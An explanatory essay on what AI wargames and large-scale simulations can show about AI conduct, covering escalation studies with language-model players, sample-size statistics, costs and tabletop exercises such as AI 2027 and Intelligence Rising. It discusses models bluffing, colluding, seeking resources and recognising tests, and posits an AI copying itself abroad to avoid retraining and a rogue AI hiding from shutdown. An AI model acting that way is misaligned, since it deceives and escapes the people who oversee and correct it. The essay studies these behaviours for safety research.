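# Simulating advanced AI systems in wargames: what large-scale runs can and cannot show about how they would act

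## What these simulations are and what they are asked to show

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which opposing players make decisions and face the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, devised rules for representing tactical manoeuvres, and the Chief of the Prussian General Staff saw them demonstrated in 1824. Armies adopted the method to train officers and test plans. During the Cold War, American analysts simulated political crises as well as battles, because nobody had experience of a crisis between nuclear powers.

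Researchers have recently also used the method to study AI systems, by placing one in a simulated war, race or society and watching what it does. Their motive is similar. Nobody wants to wait for a real situation to see some of the behavior that matters most, such as how an AI system acts when it has authority over weapons.

Most of the systems in these experiments are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text, including plans and decisions. A language model by itself only responds to the text it is given, so programmers turn it into an AI agent by adding software that lets it act over many steps, with tools and often with a memory of what has happened so far.

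### One turn of a border dispute

Suppose two countries, Tessia and Orlund, both claim an island in the river between them. One morning Orlund's police arrest five Tessian surveyors there. Each country has a player, which may be a person, a team or an AI agent. Each player gets a briefing on the country's history, army and aims, and on the arrest. The players then choose their moves without seeing each other's. Some games have an action menu, which is a fixed list of moves. Tessia's player would then pick one of perhaps a dozen options, ranging from a written protest to shelling the police post. In a free-form game, the player writes its own move. Suppose Tessia sends two battalions to the riverbank and calls it an exercise, while Orlund offers to free the surveyors in return for talks.

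An adjudicator then decides what happens. The adjudicator can be a person, a set of rules or another language model. Here, it decides that Orlund's scouts spot the battalions an hour before the offer goes out, Orlund's cabinet withdraws the offer, and the surveyors stay in jail. Both players read the outcome, and the second turn begins.

Tessia's troop movement was an escalation, a move to a higher level of threat or violence, even if the player meant it only as a precaution. The game ends after ten or twenty turns, in a settlement, in a war or because time is up. One complete game is called a run. A second run from the same briefing will probably go differently, because people choose differently the next time and language models usually pick their words partly at random.

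The adjudicator determined much of the outcome. With slower scouts, the same two moves might have led to talks. Readers who learn only that the crisis got worse can't tell whether the players or the adjudicator caused it, so a useful report of such an experiment includes the moves as well as the outcomes.

Some military professionals would not call a simulation a wargame if software played both sides. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO Allied Command Transformation, requires human players and classes automated play as "computer or simulation-assisted analysis and not a wargame". AI researchers use the word more loosely, but the objection has some merit. A game with human players provides information about how people decide, while a game between language models mainly provides information about the models. That makes it less useful for planning a campaign, but it is why someone who wants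 to know how the models behave would run one.

### Who plays whom

The simulations come in three designs. In one, people play the AI, usually in a tabletop exercise where a facilitator leads players in a room through several rounds. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on games about the race to build advanced AI, describes tabletop exercises as often simplified versions of scenarios that would need a full-scale wargame, sometimes longer than a week, to simulate with high fidelity.

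The AI may be cleverer than the person playing its role. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* describes how two dozen officers and civilian experts worked on this problem at the US Army War College's invitation in 2019. They suggested giving the "AI" side more time, more people on its team, or a current view of the board while its opponents saw the position from a turn or two earlier. These handicaps imitate speed and better information fairly well, but they can't supply a strategy that no human would think of. Such a game records how people expect an AI to act and how other people respond to it.

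In another design, AI agents play states or firms. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had one language model play all eight fictional nations in each simulation, over 14 turns that each represented a day. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and could send private messages to the others. Each action had fixed numerical effects on variables such as military capacity and GDP, and a separate language model summarised the consequences for the next day's briefing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) gives its language models a narrower role. They decide on investment, regulation and funding, while rules determine the market, the scores and the next state of the world.

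The remaining design puts many AI agents into one simulated world, often without a set conflict, and lets them interact. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) summarises the early work, in which agents with memory, planning and a means of communication coordinated their activities, formed social relationships and showed patterns of behaviour as a group. These simulations mostly show how the group behaves, and it can be hard to trace that behaviour back to any one agent's decision.

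### Studying war and studying AI

The same software can be used to study the problem in a wargame's scenario or the models that play it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduces Snow Globe, a program that automates games in which players aren't limited to a preset list of moves. It is meant to make wargaming easier, so that analysts can learn more about the problem in the scenario. Rivera and colleagues wanted to learn about the models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Payne claims the results should both help national security professionals and show how the models reason.

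Whether a result counts as an error depends on what the simulation is meant to study. If Orlund's player is standing in for a human prime minister and orders an air strike that no prime minister would order, the simulation has failed as a study of war. The same air strike is a finding if the question is what an AI agent would do with a prime minister's powers. Payne's condition that researchers calibrate the method against known patterns of human reasoning applies to the study of war. To check a study of AI conduct, researchers need to compare it with what AI agents do when they have real work and real powers.

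Researchers use most of these simulations to study conduct that would be dangerous in a capable system, and the design has to suit the conduct being studied. Escalation is the easiest to measure. Researchers rank the possible moves by severity beforehand and record how far up the ranking the player goes. Deception is harder to measure because they have to know what the player intended as well as what it announced. Payne has each model declare a public signal and choose a private action every turn, and the two need not match. If a player announces a withdrawal and orders an attack in the same turn, that looks like a bluff. Comparing signals with actions over several turns also shows whether a player keeps its agreements.

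To test whether an AI system seeks resources, the designers must include resources such as money, territory or computing power in the game and let the system acquire more than its task requires. Collusion can appear only if the systems can communicate and would gain from an arrangement that the people they work for would reject. A test of rule-breaking under pressure needs a clear rule and a situation where obeying it is a disadvantage, such as a deadline that a player who follows the rule will miss.

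### What a result can support

Suppose that in one of these experiments, the AI agent playing Tessia shelled the police post. One might draw three kinds of conclusion from this, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The most modest kind of result is a possibility finding, which is evidence that a behaviour can occur under particular conditions. One run can be enough, provided the record shows that the agent chose the move. Payne's game, for example, contains random accidents in which the software occasionally replaces a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and these shouldn't be counted as the model's decisions. However, twenty peaceful runs don't establish that the agent would never shell anyone.

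Twenty runs without a shelling establish little about how likely a shelling is. If p is the chance of a shelling in any one run and the runs are independent, the chance of twenty clean runs is (1 − p) to the power of 20, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 0.14. By the usual statistical standard, twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a shelling rate as high as one run in seven. After 3,000 clean runs, the corresponding figure is about one in a thousand. This is why running simulations in bulk on large computers is appealing, although the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of the rate inside the simulation.

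A comparison finding is a claim that a behaviour is more common under one condition, or in one model, than another. It requires many runs on each side, and the two sides should differ only in the thing under study. Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in three starting scenarios: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack. They used the same model as adjudicator throughout, so a difference between two players can't come from which model summarised the consequences. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies the language of the prompt in a nuclear crisis.

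The sample size that matters in such comparisons is usually the number of runs. Payne's tournament produced 329 turns of play but only 21 games, and the turns within a game depend on one another. If Tessia shells the post on day two, for example, days three to ten will all look violent. Twenty-one games is a small sample once it is divided by model and scenario.

The most ambitious conclusion is a frequency forecast, a claim about how often the behaviour will occur in real use. Besides the rate in the simulation, this requires knowing how often the real system will meet each kind of situation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent shells a target in 30% of crisis weeks and 0.1% of quiet weeks. If one week in a hundred is a crisis, the overall rate is about 0.4% a week. If one in ten is, the rate for the same agent is about 3%, nearly eight times as high. Running more simulations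 cannot establish how common crises are. A forecast also requires the simulated agent to resemble the one in use, including its instructions and tools, and some record of real conduct to check against.

Careful researchers mostly do not go this far. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook already recognized a similar limit for games between people. It states that a wargame can show that something is plausible but cannot definitively predict that it is probable, and that several games with different players or starting conditions support firmer conclusions than one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* makes claims only about patterns, not exact values.

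### Whether it holds outside the game

Whether the rate in the simulation matches the rate in the world is a question of external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Internal validity concerns whether the result is sound within that setting, for example whether the deadline caused the shelling or something else differed between the two sets of runs. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), on simulated populations of AI agents, treats internal validity as the necessary first step. That seems right, because researchers who don't know what produced a result inside the game have no definite finding to apply outside it.

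The question is older than language models. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) drew on three gaming experiments to compare decisions and escalation in games with those in real crises. It came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that pioneered crisis games. The same year, Robert Levine, who was sceptical of the whole practice, debated it with William Jones and the economist Thomas Schelling in drafts that circulated inside RAND. The blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007) describes the debate. It reports that Levine complained of "ersatz people", meaning that the players were not the leaders they portrayed. He also feared that a plausible scenario would come to seem probable to those who had played it, and that readers would take game results for evidence.

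The complaint about ersatz people is weaker when the subject is AI, because the language model in the game can be the same one somebody plans to use, but it still applies. Rivera and colleagues tested models from 2023, which newer ones have since replaced, and they warn that their prompts probably affected the behaviour. They ask readers not to take the results as "strong indications about how high-stake decision-making agents would act in general". But they point out that a military user would also give a model goals and historical context, so some of the risk may carry over. A model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness), a problem Levine didn't have to consider in this form.

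External validity can also differ between parts of a result. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that AI agents can reproduce the overall course of cooperation in a human group while the individual agents behave unlike the individual people. Such a simulation might be adequate for a limited forecast of the group under similar conditions, but it would be a poor guide to the effects of an intervention. Comparisons between models may also hold outside the simulation even when the measured rates do not. If an artificial setting makes every model somewhat more warlike, the ranking of two models can still be correct, but only if the setting affects both in roughly the same way.

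### What would never occur to the designers

Every wargame, however many runs it has, is subject to what Schelling called an impossibility theorem. In his essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, he wrote that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can make a list of "the things that would never occur to him".

Schelling meant the passage as an argument for games. It explains that an opponent with a mind of his own will do things that an analyst working alone would not have put on the list. Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) reprints it at length. For this reason, Schelling had insisted in the 1964 exchange that a game needs at least two separate decision centres, neither of which knows the other's plans.

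Games are limited because the same theorem applies to everyone in the room. A game adds the opponent's imagination to the analyst's, but some things still occur to neither. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said in 1950 that the Naval War College had played the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze tactics towards the end of the war".

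A language model playing a wargame might make a move that no one in the project had thought of, which is the benefit Schelling had in mind. But when copies of one model play every side, as in the game of Rivera and colleagues, the decision centres differ only in the information they have, and they may well share blind spots. An action menu limits the players further, since a player given 27 actions can choose only among those. Free-form moves remove that limit, but the adjudicator must then decide what follows from a move that nobody foresaw.

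## Running wargames in bulk on large computers

Wargame organisers have to find human experts, brief them and keep them in a room for days, so they usually run a scenario only a handful of times. When software plays every side, the same scenario can run a thousand times overnight. Several groups want to run wargames this way, though not all of them want to learn about AI.

### The proposals

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland that works largely for the US government, has a programme called GenWar, short for generative wargaming, and announced a dedicated GenWar Lab in October 2025. Edward White, who leads the tabletop part, described a goal of playing "potentially hundreds of wargames in a matter of days" and searching the outcomes for patterns. The programme's web page, *Generative Wargaming*, gives a lower figure of dozens of alternative futures.

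In GenWar TTX, the tabletop part, AI agents act as advisers and enemy leaders, and one purpose Johns Hopkins APL lists for it is exploring how AI agents behave. GenWar Sim connects AI players to the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM), a program that American defence analysts use to model weapons and simulate battles. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes how the connection began. An analyst normally plans how each ship or aircraft will behave, codes the plan into AFSIM and studies the output to see what worked best. APL gave this job to a language model. Its test scenario had two friendly ("blue") players and one enemy ("red") player, and a person or a model could play any of the three.

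GenWar mainly serves military planners, who want to learn about the war rather than the model. So does WarMatrix, a US Air Force platform that uses AI to speed up the analysis of wargames. Jamison (2026) reports in *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform* that the platform was first used operationally in a two-week game in March 2026, in which more than 150 participants tested ideas about future forces.

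In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) aim to study the AI itself. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows what makes such players escalate. They ran each case only a few times, so they call for controlled games with AI players at a much larger scale.

Some AI safety researchers want to go well beyond two or three players and put large populations of AI agents into a simulated economy or society before companies release such agents into the real one. They argue that testing agents one at a time can't reveal harm that comes from how they interact. For example, two trading agents that each behave well alone might together cause a price collapse. In a large simulation, researchers could change one thing, such as whether agents can make binding promises or how many of them are malicious, and see whether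 the society does better or worse. They could also use the very agents that worry them, which is impossible when simulating people.

*Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* introduces grim, a chat program meant to automate wargames about catastrophes, including ones that AI causes. It comes from Sentinel, a group that prepares for global emergencies. Sentinel hopes to run 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames because it believes people underrate dangers nobody has thought of yet. People still play in grim, usually as themselves, while language models decide what happens to them, so the games test emergency plans more than they test AI.

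None of these plans names a supercomputer. A brief search found no government or laboratory proposal to use one to study how AI systems act, though such a proposal may exist.

### RAND's red and blue agents

Automated players are older than language models. In the early 1980s RAND built a wargame of worldwide conventional and nuclear conflict for the Pentagon, in which software could play any or all of the sides (Bennett and Davis, 1984, *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*). Games between people included political detail that mathematical models of combat mostly left out, but they were harder to repeat. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, hoped to combine the best of both by replacing the human teams with decision rules and adding a model of the military forces, so that analysts could work through many scenarios instead of one.

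A program called the Red Agent played the Soviet Union, and a Blue Agent played the United States. In *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models*, Schwabe (1985) describes each agent as a hierarchy of models, from the national leadership down to the commanders of individual theatres of war. The models followed rules that a person could read and a computer could execute. An invented example is "if our front is collapsing and the enemy has used nuclear weapons, ask for authority to use them too." RAND also designed branching war plans that set the range of strategies the agents could choose from.

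If the Red Agent escalated, researchers could look for the rule responsible. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, found that the rigour needed to write such rules could change an analyst's basic view of how a conflict escalates and de-escalates. A language model has no such rule to look up. It can write an explanation of its move, but the explanation may not describe what caused the move. But a language model isn't confined to branches that somebody wrote in advance.

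RAND's agents also served a different purpose. The Red Agent represented a theory of Soviet behaviour, so an error in the theory would have affected every game. Davis thought a great advantage of the system was that analysts could vary the enemy's strategy, which most combat simulations left implicit in their data. Varying the strategy is still a good reason to run many games. A rule-based player with no random element always makes the same choice in the same situation, so analysts learn nothing from replaying a scenario unless they change something. Language models vary from run to run, which makes it tempting to replay one scenario and judge the strength of the evidence by the number of runs.

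### One automated game, step by step

Suppose a program now runs the dispute between Tessia and Orlund. It first loads the briefings, each side's forces and the rule for ending the game. It then writes a prompt for each player, containing the briefing, everything the player's country knows so far and the required answer format.

Tessia's model replies that it will send a coastguard cutter to stop Orlund's supply boat. The program checks that the reply is readable and the move is legal, and prompts the model again if either check fails. A careful designer also records refusals, because if the program repeats the prompt until the model agrees to fight and leaves the refusals out of the record, the results will overstate the model's willingness to fight.

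The next step is adjudication. In grim, a "forecaster" model lists possible outcomes and weights each one, the program draws one at random according to the weights, and a "game master" model writes it into the story. Here the forecaster might give a 60% chance that the supply boat turns back, 30% that the cutter's crew boards it peacefully and 10% that somebody opens fire, and the program might draw gunfire. GenWar Sim would instead translate the order into instructions for AFSIM, which could calculate, say, whether the cutter's radar detects the boat in time. The physics calculation gives that part of the outcome a firmer basis, but it can't determine whether Orlund's cabinet will back down.

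The program then updates the state of the world, saves the moves and the random draws, shows each player only what its country would know, and starts the next turn. At the end it records the results under headings the researchers chose in advance, such as the highest level of violence on each side. Because the games are independent, thousands can run at the same time.

Every game inherits the assumptions of the design. If the design gives an encounter a 10% chance of leading to gunfire when the real chance is 2%, ten thousand games will contain about five times too many shootings, and each one will give the players a reason to escalate further.

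### A billion agents

Guan, He and colleagues (2025) describe the largest simulation, Light Society, in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*. They say that many earlier studies needed dozens of graphics processors and weeks to simulate up to a million agents, and that the largest of those studies reached about ten million. Light Society simulates people, but anyone simulating a society of AI agents on that scale would face the same engineering problem.

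In their largest experiment, each of the billion agents agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected 20% are influencers, and the rest listen to them. In each round, a random 1% of the influencers address all the listeners they are linked to, and each of those listeners may change its opinion. The simulation lasts 100 rounds, so each influencer speaks once on average.

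Asking a language model about every one of these encounters wasn't feasible. Guan and colleagues instead put about 400,000 sample encounters per topic to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, and trained a small neural network to imitate its answers. Such a network is called a surrogate model, because it stands in for a model that needs more computing power. The agents share 10,000 personal profiles drawn from the World Values Survey, an international poll. With 10,000 possible speakers, 10,000 possible listeners and three possible opinions for each, there are 900 million combinations. The surrogate computed an answer for every combination in advance, and the program looks up these answers during the run.

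The billion agents are 10,000 characters with about 100,000 copies each, and the run doesn't use a language model. The agents have no memory of earlier conversations. Two copies of a character differ only in their current opinion and their place in the network.

Light Society's other shortcuts are less drastic. An event queue sorts upcoming events by time and priority, and the program processes events of the same kind together when they are due at the same time. A mixture of models lets the program send some decisions to a full language model and others to a surrogate or a table. A cache stores earlier answers and reuses them when the same or a nearly identical question comes up.

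Guan and colleagues measured how much fidelity is lost by using the surrogate. They tested five designs on the unemployment statement, comparing how often listeners changed their minds under each design and under Gemini. The neural network came closest but was still off by 8.6 percentage points, while the worst design was off by 19.4. Accuracy on single encounters was a poor predictor of these errors. On a statement about a future city on Mars, two versions of the same network scored 0.843 and 0.835 on a standard accuracy measure, but the higher-scoring version missed the rate of opinion change by 7.1 points and the other by only 2.5. The team therefore considered both measures when choosing the surrogate for the main run.

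In a test with 10,000 agents, the opinion curves kept roughly the same shape whether the surrogate made none of the decisions or all of them. This is reasonable support for using the surrogate to study the broad course of opinion, but it doesn't help much with dangerous conduct, which may be rare. If Gemini did something alarming in one encounter out of 10,000, the 400,000 samples would contain about 40 cases, and a surrogate that always gives the most likely answer would probably never reproduce one. The table also allows only three answers, so an agent can't do anything its designers didn't list.

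The other shortcuts can also distort the results of a crisis game. A cache gives the same answer each time a question is repeated, even if the model would have varied its answers. A cache that accepts near matches might also reuse an answer when an important detail has changed, such as whether a patrol is armed. Agents in the same batch all respond to the situation as it stood before the batch, so they can't react to one another. That matters little when opinions drift over months, but it could decide the outcome when two commanders have minutes to respond.

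Guan and colleagues also ran smaller simulations in which a language model made every decision. One compared the same 1,000 agents on six networks. On a sparse network of the type they used for the billion agents, 39% of agents ended up sceptical of the statement under discussion and 33% supported it. On a sample of real friendships from the streaming site Twitch, where agents had about 54 connections each instead of 6, 54% ended up sceptical and 5% supported it. Adding more agents to the sparse network wouldn't have revealed this difference.

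### What more runs buy

Suppose a researcher counts the games in which Tessia opens fire. If p is the rate inside the simulation and n is the number of independent games, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a rate of 50%, 21 games (the size of Payne's tournament) give a margin of error of 21 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71%. With 1,000 games the margin is 3 points, and with 10,000 it's 1 point. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games.

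If Tessia never opens fire in n games, this formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. When n is large, the highest rate compatible with that result, by the usual 5% standard, is roughly 3/n. The last column of this table shows the chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once, assuming it occurs in one game out of 10,000.

| Games | Margin of error at a rate of 50% | Upper bound if the behaviour never occurs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour at least once |
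|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 points | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 0.03% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.003% | over 99.9% |

The best reason to run games in bulk is to catch rare behaviour. A small study would almost certainly miss a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 games, while a large one has a good chance of catching it, and a single case is enough for a possibility finding. This fits Matlin's (2026) argument in *Position* that the proper use of open-ended wargames with language models today is to stress-test AI agents that would influence decisions. In his view, such games can expose failures but can't serve as a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

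The table covers only random variation between games. Suppose an agent would open fire in 30% of real crises of this kind, but does so in 50% of simulated ones because the briefing is so warlike. Running more games doesn't reduce this 20-point bias. The margin of error falls to 20 points after about 24 games and to 1 point after 10,000, when the researcher will confidently report a rate between 49% and 51%, about 20 points too high.

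In Light Society, Guan and colleagues repeated a billion-agent simulation five times, and the spread between runs was never more than 0.006% of the average. They reasonably take this as evidence that a single run isn't a fluke, but the agreement mostly reflects the number of agents, since 800 million coin tosses would give a similarly tiny spread. They then changed the language of conversations about whether short videos reduce attention spans. Listeners changed their minds in 30.1% of encounters in Chinese and 25.3% in French, and this difference carried over into the full simulation. They advise other researchers to compare models and languages, and to treat the outputs as hypotheses about real societies, not as evidence on their own.

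It's usually better to spread a fixed number of games over many scenarios than to replay a few. Suppose a researcher can run 10,000 games, and the rate of violence averages 50% but varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. Playing 10 scenarios 1,000 times each gives a margin of error of about 12 points for the average, because 10 scenarios are a small sample of the possible ones. Playing 1,000 scenarios 10 times each reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. Even then, the average is useful only if the scenarios resemble the crises the agent will face, and adding scenarios doesn't remove a flaw they all share, such as the warlike tone of the briefings.

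### What ten thousand games cost

The language models in Payne's nuclear-crisis games wrote 760,000 words in total, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. That's about 36,000 words, or 48,000 tokens, per game. A token is the unit of text that language models process and that companies charge for, averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

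If each game uses 50,000 output tokens at $20 per million, it costs $1. Ten thousand games would use 500 million tokens and cost $10,000.

Companies also charge for the text that models read. Suppose a game has two players and 16 turns, and each player rereads the whole record before every move. The record averages half its final length, or about 25,000 tokens, so the 32 readings total 800,000 tokens a game. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, reading adds $1.60 a game, more than the cost of writing, and brings the total for ten thousand games to $26,000. Models that reason at length before each move could multiply the output cost several times, while discounts for rereading the same text would reduce the input cost.

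Time isn't a serious obstacle either. At 50 tokens a second, a model needs about 17 minutes to write one game. With 100 games running at once, 10,000 games take a little over a day. Ordinary commercial services could therefore easily run hundreds of games in days, the figure from APL. Kevin Mather, who leads GenWar, told Johns Hopkins APL that he eventually wants a tool on decision-makers' personal computers that lets them run many repetitions quickly. The language model might still run in a large data centre, but each user would need only a small share of its capacity.

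Reading the results is harder. Ten thousand games at 36,000 words each come to 360 million words, which would take one person about 12 years of full-time reading. Another language model therefore has to do most of the reading, and its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an attack on civilians occurs in one game out of 1,000, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the peaceful games. It will produce about 100 false alarms and find at most 10 real cases. Researchers can check the flagged games by hand, but to find attacks the model missed, they must also read a random sample of the games it labelled peaceful.

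### Which simulations need a supercomputer

A crisis game between a few language models doesn't need a large computer, even if the researcher runs it ten thousand times. A simulation of a large population does need one if a full language model makes every decision. If each of a billion agents wrote 100 tokens per round, at $20 per million tokens, one round would cost $2 million and 100 rounds would cost $200 million.

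Light Society avoids that computation, and its largest run may not need a supercomputer. At one byte per entry, its table of 900 million answers would fit in a laptop's memory. The network's roughly three billion links would take up about 12 gigabytes. By this rough estimate, one large server could hold the whole simulation once the surrogate has generated the answers. But a study of AI conduct needs the actual model behind the agents, so it can't replace that model with a surrogate.

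Long simulations are also expensive. A town of 1,000 AI agents that each make a decision every ten minutes, 16 hours a day, would make about 35 million decisions in a simulated year. If an agent reads 5,000 tokens of memory and writes 200 tokens for each decision, one run costs about $490,000 at the prices above. A researcher who wanted a thousand runs, to measure how often such a town goes wrong, would need nearly half a billion dollars or a very large computer of their own. More machines would allow more towns to run at once, but would do little to speed up a single town, because each decision depends on the ones before it.

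Detailed physics can also require a supercomputer, for example to model thousands of missiles, sensors and aircraft at fine resolution and repeat the battle many times. Whether this detail helps a study of AI conduct depends on what the AI player can see. If the player only reads a text message that radar contact has been lost, a more detailed radar model can affect its behaviour only by changing when that message appears.

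## Exercises in which people play the AI

Some of the most influential games about advanced AI need hardly any computing power. A few people spend an afternoon around a table deciding how to deal with an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so somebody also has to decide how it behaves. Three such exercises (Intelligence Rising, a game based on the forecast *AI 2027*, and RAND's "Day After AGI" series) handle this differently, and only the *AI 2027* game gives the AI's role to a player.

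### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. Players usually form four teams, which represent the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most games have 8 to 12 players and, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, last four to five hours. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, three facilitators who also helped design the game describe what they learned from running it 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

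A turn represents two years. Each team writes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the other teams are doing. It can keep either choice secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, taking into account each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. If China's team tries to steal Alphabet's research, for example, the result may depend on a dice roll and on which side has more cyber power.

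A technology tree, a chart of which discoveries lead to which others, sets the AI's capabilities. It has four levels, and the top one is "radically transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe, usually even if the teams have agreed to slow down until they can verify safety with great confidence.

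If several teams deploy systems, each rolls separately, and the world is safe only if every roll succeeds. Suppose each system has a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure). The world would then be safe 70% of the time with one system but only 34% of the time with three. The facilitators report that more than one team often reaches the top level on the final turn. The extra danger in those games comes from the dice rule, so it isn't evidence about how real AI systems would behave.

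The players' own decisions are more informative. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They told governments that safety was important but often neglected it until the end. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and at least one team usually broke it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players knew about the dangers.

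This suggests that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make people stop when they are close to winning. But a team probably gains nothing by waiting on the last turn, and no player has to live with the consequences of a bad roll. Real executives might be more careful, or the money at stake might make them less careful. Simulations in which language models play the AI firms don't show which is true either, since the models may not decide as executives would.

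Some of the other findings depend heavily on the game's design. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, partly to surprise the players, and set up the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't act early. Governments fell behind in most games, as expected from this setup. The designers say the accelerated timetable turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates. This supports the game's assumptions about the speed of progress, but it isn't evidence of what an advanced system would do.

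Who plays also matters. The facilitators found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about AI safety as the American one. They write that they have become more accepting of China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. Yet 21 of the games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The cautious China in these games may therefore reflect what Westerners interested in AI imagine rather than how the Chinese government would act. It must be even harder to portray an AI system more intelligent than any human.

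The facilitators are open about the limits of their evidence. They designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper, and they acknowledge that they pushed its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They regularly compared notes, so their three sets of impressions aren't independent. They also completed the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the paper relies on memory and uses words like "often" instead of counts.

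### Steven Adler's afternoon as a rogue AI

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, forecasts that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. It has two possible endings, one of them terrible for humanity. The same team runs an exercise that lets players look for other endings. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI.

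About a dozen people took part. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The players tried to achieve their characters' goals while a facilitator guided the game. The AI became more capable each round, including at training its successors, at the pace given in the forecast.

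Dice determined the AI's values. The organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. Adler's roll gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it couldn't have both. He admits that he is "not actually a superintelligence" and that a real one would probably have had better plans than any of his.

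Suppose that, in such a game, the company decides to retrain the AI, and the AI's player responds by copying the system to a rented data centre abroad. A dice roll determined that the AI wants to survive, the forecast determined its technical skill, the player thought of the plan, and the facilitator decides whether the copy gets out. None of this comes from an AI system. Repeating the game would only show how often the dice produce such an AI, and the organisers set those odds.

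Such a game can still reveal a weakness in the defences. If an ordinary person finds a way around every safeguard that the other players propose, a more capable AI could probably find it too. One game might be enough to show this, provided the plan would also work in reality, which a facilitator may not be able to judge. A player's failure to find a way out is much less informative, because a more capable AI might still find one. Neither result shows whether a real AI would want to escape.

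A person playing a more intelligent AI is a bit like an actor playing a great mathematician, who can announce a proof but can't supply it. Giving the player extra time or a larger team, as proposed at the Army War College, probably wouldn't change that. Organisers who limit the AI to the plans its player thinks of will probably understate what it can do, while those who let it succeed without a plan are assuming that it would succeed.

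In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes another exercise based on *AI 2027*. Players in Washington, including former government officials, faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. They shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a highly intelligent system was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone by social engineering, hacking or "something we'd never even think of".

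The players may well have been right that a hidden AI could overcome the rest of the world. But somebody who doubts this would learn nothing from the ending, because the players' belief decided the game. Schelling's theorem makes this problem hard to avoid, because the players could say that the AI would find a move they hadn't imagined, but they couldn't make that move and see whether it worked. The shutdown offers a more useful lesson. It was slow enough for a copy of the AI to hide, and it also switched off other AI systems that might have helped to fight the rogue one. Officials could examine both problems without first agreeing on what a superintelligence can do.

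### RAND's Day After AGI games

RAND's series is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at most or all intellectual tasks. The designers write the crisis in advance. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. Rich Girven of RAND earlier counted 52 sessions covering nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of play.

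In a typical session, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. The players hear a briefing, discuss their options and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. The session lasts two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

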